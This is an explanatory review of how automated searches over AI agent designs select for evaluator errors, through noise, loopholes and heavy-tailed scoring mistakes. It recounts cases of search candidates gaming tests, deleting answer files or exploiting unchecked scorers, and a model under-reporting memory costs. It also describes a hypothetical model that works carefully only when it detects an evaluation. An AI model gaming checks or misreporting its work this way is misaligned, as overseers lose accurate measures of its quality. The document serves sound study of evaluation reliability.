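# Goodhart effects from selecting among many candidate agent designs

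## What does an automated search over agent designs do, and what does it rank by?

A large language model takes in text and returns text. To make it carry out a task over many steps, developers add software that writes its prompts, runs the commands it issues, feeds the results back, keeps notes and decides when to stop. This software is the agent design, which engineers also call a scaffold or harness, and together with the model it forms an agent. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a harness as prompts, tools, memory, verification routines and control logic.

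Until recently, people wrote agent designs by hand. In an automated search, a language model (the proposer) writes many candidate designs, a program (the evaluator) scores each one on a set of tasks, and the search keeps the candidates with the highest scores. The weights of the model inside each candidate stay fixed. The search ranks candidates only by their scores, so it may keep one whose score is high because of an error in the scoring.

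### The same model inside different designs

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, tested GPT-3.5 in various agent designs on MGSM, a multilingual benchmark of mathematics problems. The model solved 28.0% of the problems when prompted to reason before answering, 39.0% in a design where several instances of the model debate, and 53.4% in the best design that their search found. Scores varied much less on graduate-level science questions, from 26.9% to 34.6%. They guess that a design can catch calculation errors and invented facts but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

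The changes that raise a score are often simple. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a coding agent that had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The search raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in Python code repositories, from 20.0% to 50.0% without changing the underlying model. The edits included letting the agent view a file by line range instead of whole, replace a string instead of overwriting the file, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best.

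Sometimes a low score means only that an agent's answers were in the wrong format. DGM-Hyperagents is a successor system in which the code that proposes changes can itself be changed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's starting agent scored 0.0 at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the early gain came from learning that format.

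### One turn of the loop

Hu and colleagues call their algorithm Meta Agent Search. They wrote a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for querying a model, so the proposer only has to write the candidate itself, a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. The search runs in turns, starting with an archive of well-known hand-made designs.

1. GPT-4, as the proposer, reads the archive of earlier designs and their scores.
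2. It describes an idea for a new design in words, writes the code, and goes over the result twice to check that the idea is new.
3. The evaluator runs the new design, with GPT-3.5 inside it, on a set of validation questions. If errors come up, the proposer revises the design, up to five times.
4. The design goes into the archive with its score, and the next turn begins.

One test bed was ARC, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The validation set held 20 questions, and the evaluator scored every design on them five times to average out variation in the model's outputs. In the third turn, the proposer wrote a design that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to reuse that pattern. The best design of the run had an elaborate feedback mechanism whose components first appeared in turns 5, 11 and 12, in designs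 that did not score especially well at the time. A later candidate can thus reuse code from a design archived many turns earlier.

Hu and colleagues kept 60 further ARC questions for testing. But they also used the test score for selection when they chose the three designs with the highest accuracy on those questions to try with other models.

Meta Agent Search has no explicit step for choosing a parent, because the proposer is given the archive and can build on any design in it. Most later systems add a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule is to edit the best design so far and replace it only if the new version scores higher. AIDE² uses this rule, and Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AIDE² to produce a run of 100 candidates in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

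The Darwin Gödel Machine stores every candidate that still runs and can still edit code. It picks parents at random from this store. A candidate's odds of being picked rise with its score, fall with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reach zero. A design that scores lower than its parent can therefore still have descendants, and the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two such drops in score. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has no rule for choosing parents. Its proposer can read the code, scores and execution logs of all earlier candidates and chooses which files to open. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per turn.

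Other searches split the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. In *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for document-retrieval algorithms, each island also sorts its programs into a grid by code length and by how much they differ from the rest. A new program takes a cell only if it outscores the program already there or the cell is empty, so a mediocre program can survive if it is unusual.

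### How many candidates real searches score

Published searches over whole agents are small, and most score between a handful and a hundred candidates per run. The table below includes two second-hand entries: the Self-Improving Coding Agent, as described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), and a rerun of Meta-Harness on four benchmarks in *HERO* (2026). The last row, included for contrast, is a search over ordinary programs from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026).

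| Search | Candidates in one run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench | 5 rounds | Wang and colleagues |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 15 iterations | *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* |
| Meta-Harness, rerun | 12 to 33 (three per iteration) | *HERO* |
| Meta Agent Search | 25 on ARC, 30 on each other benchmark | Hu and colleagues |
| Meta-Harness | 40 on text classification, about 60 typically | Lee and colleagues |
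| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 80 or 100 iterations | Zhang and colleagues |
| AIDE² | 100 | Srikanth and colleagues |
| Program search | 200 | Oved and colleagues |

The "thousands of candidates" that people associate with these methods come from program search, where each candidate is an algorithm or a mathematical construction rather than an agent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search, and its open counterpart OpenEvolve repeat their loop hundreds to thousands of times. Oved and colleagues reached 8,000 proposals for each pairing of task and method, but only across 40 separate runs of 200 each.

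The time and computation needed to score each candidate probably explain most of the difference. An evaluator can score a scheduling program by running it, but scoring an agent means running a language model through many steps on dozens of tasks. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, and a single evaluation in Meta-Harness could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs. An argument about agent search that assumes thousands of candidates therefore relies either on evidence from program search or on a forecast that agent searches will grow.

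### The selection score and what it stands in for

The number by which a search ranks its candidates is the selection score. In the plainest case it is the share of tasks solved. With $n$ tasks and $m$ tries at each, candidate $a$ has the score

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R_{ij}(a),$$

where $R_{ij}(a)$ is 1 if the candidate solves task $i$ on try $j$ and 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues use this rule when they have tests to score with, and return the design with the highest average. *GRAFT* (2026), which evolves a population of agent programs, likewise returns the top scorer of its last population. Picking the winner is usually only part of the score's job. In many systems it also decides which candidates become parents, and the proposer reads it when planning the next edit, so a scoring error can have effects at every turn and not just the last.

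Candidates in the same search are not always scored on the same number of tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new candidate on 10 tasks and gives those that pass another 50. On SWE-bench, a candidate that solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two is tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. This is a sensible use of compute, but it gives weak candidates rougher scores than strong ones, and a candidate has to do well on a rough score before it gets a more reliable one.

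True quality is how well a candidate does what its designers want, across all the work they would like to give it. No one can compute this. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the difference between true quality and any computable score the proxy-quality gap. If both are on the same scale, the gap splits into two parts:

$$S(a) = Q(a) + L(a) + \varepsilon(a).$$

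Here $Q$ is true quality, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that would average out over unlimited fresh tasks and attempts. $L$ is the amount by which the evaluator would still consistently overrate or underrate this particular candidate. The search uses only the sum, so a point of random error raises a candidate's score as much as a point of true quality.

### Three ways an evaluator can be wrong

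Evaluation noise, the $\varepsilon$ term, comes from the finite sample of tasks and from variation in the model's outputs. If a candidate would solve 40% of all tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 randomly drawn tasks and about 3.5 on 200. Zhang and colleagues took the noise of early runs into account when they set the 40% threshold in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from varying outputs. Rerunning the 20 ARC questions in Meta Agent Search therefore couldn't reduce the error from sampling only 20 questions.

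A loophole is a systematic flaw and belongs to $L$. Suppose the tests for a coding task check that a function returns its numbers in order, but not that it returns all of them. A candidate whose code returns an empty list will pass however many times the task is repeated. Adding tasks with the same gap in their tests won't correct its high score either, so someone has to notice the gap and fix the tests.

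The remaining fault is that a candidate may be able to change the evaluator, which is software made up of test files, answer keys and a scoring script. If a candidate can write to those files, it can raise its score without attempting the task. Good tests don't prevent this, so the files need permissions that stop candidates from writing to them.

Published searches draw this boundary in different places. Lee and colleagues give the proposer a short document describing which files it may modify. In *MoMHa* (2026), another search over harnesses, the proposer can read the search tasks and every candidate's score on each one, but the candidates run in a sandbox and can use only whitelisted code. *HERO* also restricts reading by withholding evaluation examples and reference labels during the search. A proposer cannot alter a score directly through read access, but it can write a known answer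 into a candidate, which is an ordinary loophole. Zhang and colleagues remark in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its own evaluation, but they kept the evaluation fixed in their experiments.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary management, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, the starting point of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more exact definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy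 to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In agent search, if thirty designs are equally good, the top-ranked one is the one that was luckiest on its validation questions. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

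The extremal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when selection reaches candidates for which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary coding agents, those that pass more tests may well write better code, but an agent with a perfect score may have recognised the tests and returned stored answers.

Causal Goodhart effects come from intervening. For example, a proposer might find that high-scoring designs give long answers and add an instruction to write at length, which makes the answers longer but no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to make the same point about models optimised against a learned scorer. The crudest case would be overwriting the score file, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

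The adversarial variant requires an agent with goals of its own, such as a model that aims to preserve its current design and works carefully only when it detects an evaluation. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak for such strategies, and later systems as plausibly capable of them.

These variants often occur together, and an agent search can produce several of them because it selects among candidates while the proposer reads the results and edits the code. But regressional and extremal effects require only selection on an imperfect score, so they can arise even if every candidate is an honest attempt at the task and the proposer has never read any of the scoring code.

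## Why would ranking by score favour the evaluator's errors if no candidate tries to cheat?

The selection score is the sum $Q+L+\varepsilon$, so a candidate can reach the top through true quality, credit from loopholes or luck. The top scorers therefore tend to have more of all three than the average candidate. The damage depends mostly on the size and frequency of the largest errors.

### The optimizer's curse

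Noise alone can make the top-scoring option look better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In the simplest case, three options are equally good and each estimate has a normally distributed error that averages zero. The winner's estimate then exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten equal options, the figure is 1.54. The overstatement comes entirely from picking the highest estimate, since no single estimate is biased.

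*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased errors, normally distributed or not. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate B. W scores at least as high as B, but its true quality is no higher than B's. W's error, meaning its score minus its true quality, is therefore at least as large as B's. Which candidate is B doesn't depend on the scores, so B's error averages zero, and W's error must average zero or more.

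The overstatement shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually wins on merit. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces the faulty simulation results. If the three options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the winner's average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. At three standard deviations apart, the best option wins 98% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.07.

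Errors that all options share also matter less. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is either too high or too low, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the two errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. Agent searches usually give every candidate the same tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores without changing their order.

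Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects the ranking. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separated this part from the error that candidates share, in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The part specific to each rewrite made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance in its measured gain over the version it had to beat.

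### How much of a winner's lead is real

If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, a simple formula gives the real part of a lead. For a candidate whose score is $d$ points above average, the expected lead in true quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\;d.$$

A very high score requires exceptional quality, exceptional luck, or a less extreme amount of both. The last is the most likely, and in the most likely split, quality and luck each contribute in proportion to their variance. Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders have long used the same relation. When a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring exceed the average weight by just a fraction of their parents' advantage, because part of that advantage was not heritable.

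Now suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates. On average they would solve 50% of all the tasks their designers care about, and their true solve rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each candidate attempts 100 pass/fail tasks, so the random error in its score has a standard deviation of about 5 points. For simplicity, suppose each candidate gets its own random draw of tasks, which makes the errors independent. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+5^2}\approx 5.83$ points.

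The winner's score is the highest of 1,000 normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář et al., 2024) shows that the largest of $n$ draws lies about $(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean. For $n=1{,}000$ that is 3.24, so the winner scores about 18.9 points above average. Of that lead, $9/34$ (26%), or about 5.0 points, is real, and the other 13.9 points are luck. The winning design would solve 69% of the tasks used in the search but about 55% of fresh tasks. Hu and Tang measured gaps of similar size in real loops, though with fewer tasks and candidates.

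The search is still useful. Its winner is 5 points better than an average candidate, and it would be worse than average in only about 3% of such searches. The truly best of the 1,000 would be about 9.7 points above average, so ranking on a noisy score has captured roughly half of the possible improvement. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that a choice subject to the curse can be perfectly good even though the forecast of how well it will turn out is too high.

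That defence holds only if the scores are about equally noisy. Suppose one candidate scores 12 points above average on 60 tasks and another scores 8 points above average on 200. With the same 3-point spread in true quality, the formula gives an estimated true lead of 2.1 points for the first and 3.3 for the second, so a search that keeps the higher score keeps the candidate that is probably worse. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink every estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them, and to shrink the noisier ones more. When all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the estimates but doesn't change the ranking.

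### A loophole that one candidate in a thousand finds

A candidate that solves half of all tasks would pass 100 random ones by luck only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, but one that scores through a loophole in the evaluator can get full marks every time.

Suppose each new candidate has a probability $p$ of being an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. The search avoids choosing an exploit only if all $N$ candidates are honest, which has probability $(1-p)^N$ if they are independent. So an exploit wins with probability

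$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

The table adds an exploit rate of one in a thousand to the example above. The first two columns of results exclude exploits and show how far the best honest candidate leads the average.

| Candidates | Lead in score (points) | Real part of that lead (points) | Chance that an exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 21.5 | 5.7 | 99.3% |

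If noise is the only error in the scores, adding candidates always helps a little. Going from 100 to 5,000 adds 1.8 points of true quality. But the same increase takes the exploit from unlikely to win to almost certain to win, and there is no limit to how bad an exploit can be. If the exploit solves no tasks, the winner's expected true quality peaks at about 14 candidates, and beyond about 70 it is lower than that of a candidate picked at random.

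The one-in-a-thousand rate and independence are both assumptions. In a real search, the proposer edits earlier candidates, so many later candidates can inherit a top-scoring exploit.

An exploit of this kind can begin as a small change to the code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space runs short. In one program, a mutation removed the few characters that limited the length of its list. The program then kept everything, which made it useless for saving memory, but it scored well because the evaluator did not check the list's length.

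Other exploits only partly spoil a candidate. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had language models rewrite small GPU programs in a loop that kept a new version only if it ran faster on a fixed set of configurations. No prompt asked for code that suited only those configurations. Of 53 winners that clearly beat their starting program, 37 were also clearly faster on a configuration outside the set and 16 were not. In two of the 16, the hardware allowed no further speedup.

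A rare loophole is also hard to find in small tests. If one candidate in a thousand exploits it, a trial run of 100 candidates will contain no exploits 90% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for best-of-n selection, which means drawing $n$ independent samples and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose two evaluators are equally reliable except among the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of candidates. The expected quality of their winners can then differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of quality. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores therefore has almost no effect on a search of 20 candidates, however serious it is.

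### Light and heavy tails

Many cases fall between noise, which made the winner overrated, and a loophole, which could make it useless. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

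Kwa and colleagues study the expected quality of candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. They prove that if the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error instead has a heavy tail and quality a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality falls back to that of an unselected candidate as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although on average it is no worse than picking at random.

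How much quality helps a candidate reach a very high score depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose one candidate is average and another is truly 5 points better. To score 20 points above average, the first needs a 20-point error in its favour and the second needs 15. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better candidate is 43 times as likely to reach that score, and 110 times as likely to reach 25 points above average. Under a heavy tail, quality helps less as the threshold rises. For example, if the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls as $1/x^3$, which is a power law, the better candidate is 2.4 times as likely to reach 20 points above average, 2.0 times as likely to reach 25 and 1.2 times as likely to reach 100.

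Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 samples, repeating each setting 100 times. Each score was the sum of a quality with a standard deviation of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, which gave a correlation of about 0.9 between score and quality across ordinary samples. When the error was normally distributed, the winner's true quality kept rising across the whole range. They also ran six combinations with heavy-tailed errors, drawn either from a lognormal distribution or from Student's t, a bell curve with fatter tails. In five of them, quality rose at first and began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 samples. In the sixth, it peaked near the top of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has such a heavy tail that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably improved quality. Checking the evaluator on a few dozen samples would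 not have warned a developer about any of these problems.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that with power-law errors, score and quality can be negatively correlated among candidates that score above a high threshold. This happens because, under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass the threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. The worst candidates need the largest errors, so the ones that pass tend to have the highest scores.

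In the same paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule. If the overall correlation between score and quality is $\rho$, selecting a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. At $\rho=0.99$ the threshold is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, by contrast, the correlation among top scorers still falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

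The random noise in a pass rate over 100 tasks is close to normal, and since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, its error strictly speaking has no heavy tail. However, Kwa and colleagues count a bounded error as heavy-tailed in practice if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. Loopholes can produce such errors. If most candidates gain nothing from them and one in a thousand gains 50 points, very large errors are far more common than they would be under any normal distribution.

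A capped score can still contain a very large error. Gallego scored each program by its speed as a fraction of the hardware's maximum, so no score could exceed 1. Even so, one winner ran 36.5 times as fast as its starting program on the measured configurations but gave wrong results on the held-out configuration.

Gui and colleagues analysed best-of-$n$ selection when true quality has an upper limit, as a solve rate does. With independent normal errors, the selected candidate's true quality approaches that limit as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exactly exponentially, it levels off somewhere above the average. With Student's t errors, it eventually returns to the average, but this can take a very large $n$. In their simulations of up to 512 samples, quality began to fall for the t distributions with the fattest tails but was still rising at 512 for one with only slightly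 fat tails, so a rising curve does not show that the errors have light tails.

On real data, the same group tested 65 pairings of a task with a learned scoring model, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-ranked answers were rarely worse than the average one, and only in code generation. That is reassuring for ordinary best-of-n with a few dozen samples, but less so for agent searches, which mostly work on code and in some cases score more candidates than that.

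### When poor candidates have noisier scores

A light tail protects the ranking only if the size of the error does not depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues show this with a counterexample in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores every candidate perfectly except the middling ones, whose scores get normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high score almost always belongs to a middling candidate with a large error, so the expected quality of the top scorers falls back to average.

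*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats a more realistic case, in which correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. The correct ones have the higher mean, $\mu_c>\mu_w$, but the wrong ones vary more, $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. Among a few samples, the top scorer is usually correct. Among many, the more variable group supplies the extremes, and accuracy falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

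$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose sound candidates lead flawed ones by 5 points on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 4. The formula puts the crossover at about 23 candidates if the flawed candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 6, and at about 270,000 if they have a standard deviation of 5. So two searches with similar-looking evaluators could behave quite differently.

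Gui and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed errors, the winner's quality tends towards the level where errors vary most as the number of candidates grows. If that level is poor, selection eventually does worse than picking at random. Agent search could easily have errors that vary most among poor designs, because a working design gets roughly the score it deserves, while a broken one might score zero or, through some accident in the tests, full marks.

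### Qualities that the evaluator leaves out

The argument so far has treated quality as a single number. But the designers of a coding agent may want it to leave unrelated files alone and write readable code, as well as fix the bug. The tests often cover only the bug. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) analyses what happens to the qualities that an evaluator omits.

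In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and each has diminishing returns. The designers value dimension $i$ with weight $w_i$. The evaluator covers only some of the dimensions and rewards each of those with weight $r_i$. The agent then behaves as if it gave dimension $i$ the weight

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator measures it,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

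Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluator's rewards, rather than the designers' own priorities, drive the agent's behaviour. The omitted dimensions lose the most weight relative to what they are worth. Wang and Huang prove that the agent's effort on them never exceeds the ideal amount and normally falls short of it, and that the total value to the designers is lower than it could have been. They build on a 1991 result about employment by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which found that paying people for easily measured tasks draws their effort away from other tasks.

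A small example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, and the reward gives the measured one its true weight. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal split of effort is 50–50. At $\lambda=0.5$ the agent splits its effort 80–20 and loses only 5% of the total value. At $\lambda=0.9$ the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%.

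The proof concerns a single agent that allocates its effort, but it requires only that the agent behave as if it were maximising those weights. Selection could produce the same pattern without any design maximising them. Suppose two designs have the same token budget, and one uses all of it to pass the tests while the other uses a fifth of it to tidy up. The first will tend to score higher, so the search will tend to keep it.

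*Vulcan* (2025) reports something similar from a search for caching rules, which decide what to delete when a store of recently used data is full. After 50 iterations, the search had found rules that beat a simple baseline by 3 to 5.1% on the evaluator. But the language model that wrote them consistently under-reported the extra memory they used for each stored object, and rules that did well on the evaluator could still violate other properties the designers wanted.

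Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more thing that can go well or badly. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give at least 15 dimensions of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. Unless evaluation effort grows about as fast as the number of pairs, the measured share of quality shrinks towards zero. They propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and checking whether its unmeasured qualities get worse.

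The theorem measures distortion against the ideal split of effort, which no real search would reach, rather than against the candidates from before the search. A better design may therefore get more out of the same budget and improve on every dimension, including the omitted ones, while still neglecting those relative to the ideal. Wang and Huang also accept that dimensions can be linked, so careful reasoning that passes more tests may also make the code clearer. These links shrink the distortion but remove it only if the measured dimensions fully account for the omitted ones. The size of the distortion in an actual agent search depends on $\lambda$, which the theorem does not give a value for.

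### When the argument fails

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Gui and colleagues give a condition for the first case. If expected true quality never falls as score rises across all possible candidates, adding more independent candidates never makes the winner worse on average. A designer can't check this condition from the selection scores alone. Checking it requires an independent measure of quality, and for a large search that measure must cover the very top of the ranking, where candidates are few.

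A loophole does no harm if no candidate exploits it. The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates does is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the rate of exploits per candidate. This is zero when $p=0$, and only about 0.1% when $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 1,000. The rate depends on what the proposer tends to write and which files the candidates can change.

An exploit also has to outscore the honest candidates, and in a large search the best of those have been very lucky. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the honest winner scores about 19 points above average. Suppose an exploit adds 10 points to an otherwise ordinary candidate's score instead of giving it full marks. An exploit then wins about 7% of searches instead of 63%. Selection still heavily favours exploits, which make up only 0.1% of the candidates, but honest candidates win most of the time.

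Finally, the evaluator's errors may favour the right candidates. An evaluator might give undeserved credit for running the tests before submitting, for instance, and better agents may do that more often. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent. If both are normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the real share of a large lead becomes

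$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

In the worked example, $a=9$ and $b=25$. A covariance of $+5$, which is a correlation of one third, raises the winner's real lead from 5.0 points to 6.8, although the score then exaggerates the lead by 14.7 points instead of 13.9. A covariance of $-5$ cuts the real lead to 2.6 points. If the covariance is below $-9$ (a correlation of $-0.6$), the top scorer is on average worse than a candidate picked at random, even though every distribution is normal. That could happen if the changes the evaluator scores highest come at the direct expense of the work itself.

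## What exploits have automated searches selected, and did anything intend them?

Automated searches have selected exploits since at least the 1990s, long before language models could write candidates. Those early searches changed their candidates at random, so nothing in them could have intended to cheat.

### Exploits from random mutation

In digital evolution, a computer copies candidates with random changes, making more copies of those that score higher. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such searches going wrong or turning out better than expected. Several concern GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes.

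The earlier example of an empty list that passes a sorting test is real. GenProg produced it when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried to repair a sorting program that sometimes failed. Another project limited the processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the test code gave every candidate full marks. The tied scores erased the ranking, which an error shared by all candidates usually leaves unchanged.

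Exploits can also appear very early, because they are often easier to reach than a real solution. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed. The simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, and so gave a perfect score for gentleness to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

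Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. Their collection can't show how common it is, because they asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It contains 26 accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new. Dharna and colleagues argue that today's large models can make the old failures worse. Measuring how often a search selects an exploit requires checking all of its runs, including the ones where nothing looked odd.

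### An audit of 600 program searches

Oved and colleagues did this for a large set of program searches. They wanted to know whether evolutionary search beats asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best. They ran three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each of five tasks, for 600 runs in total, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to generate proposals. For comparison, they sampled 8,000 independent programs per task using only the task description, which matched the number of proposals for each pairing of task and method.

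Evolution's largest advantage over independent sampling came from an exploit, and part of its apparent advantage came from a larger token budget. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, so one proposal used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution roughly six times the computation.

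One exploit appeared in a task that asks for a program to schedule 300 transactions with the highest throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but it placed only 3 transactions, and the scorer did not check for the other 297. Oved and colleagues then reran the leading programs and credited each run only with its best complete schedule. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winners had placed every transaction.

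Three of the 120 runs on this task ended on the exploit, so someone who ran the search once would probably not have seen it. But at that rate, someone who kept the best of 40 independent runs would end up with the exploit about 64% of the time, by the same formula that gives the chance of a rare exploit appearing among many candidates. A larger token budget did not change the 5.06, because the search found the exploit early, using few tokens.

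Once the exploit appeared, it spread within the run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. In all three affected runs, the exploit filled the entire top of the archive, so Oved and colleagues had no sound program to use instead and dropped those runs. The formula for rare exploits treats candidates as independent, so it doesn't account for candidates inheriting an exploit from earlier ones.

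The audit also covered the other four scorers. The table shows what each one accepted and how many runs such a program won. The last column gives the effect on the ratio between evolution and independent sampling.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
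| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan with a false price | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM (scheduling for language-model servers) | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | Already filtered out |
| Circle packing | Nothing faulty | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing faulty | 0 of 120 | None |

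The false prices in Cloudcast were the hardest to catch. The simulator calculates the cost of a plan from network data that the program submits, rather than from the network it was given. A program that submits data with cheaper connections gets a lower bill, even though its plan delivers all the data. Rerunning the program only reproduces the wrong price, so the auditors had to compare its network with the real one.

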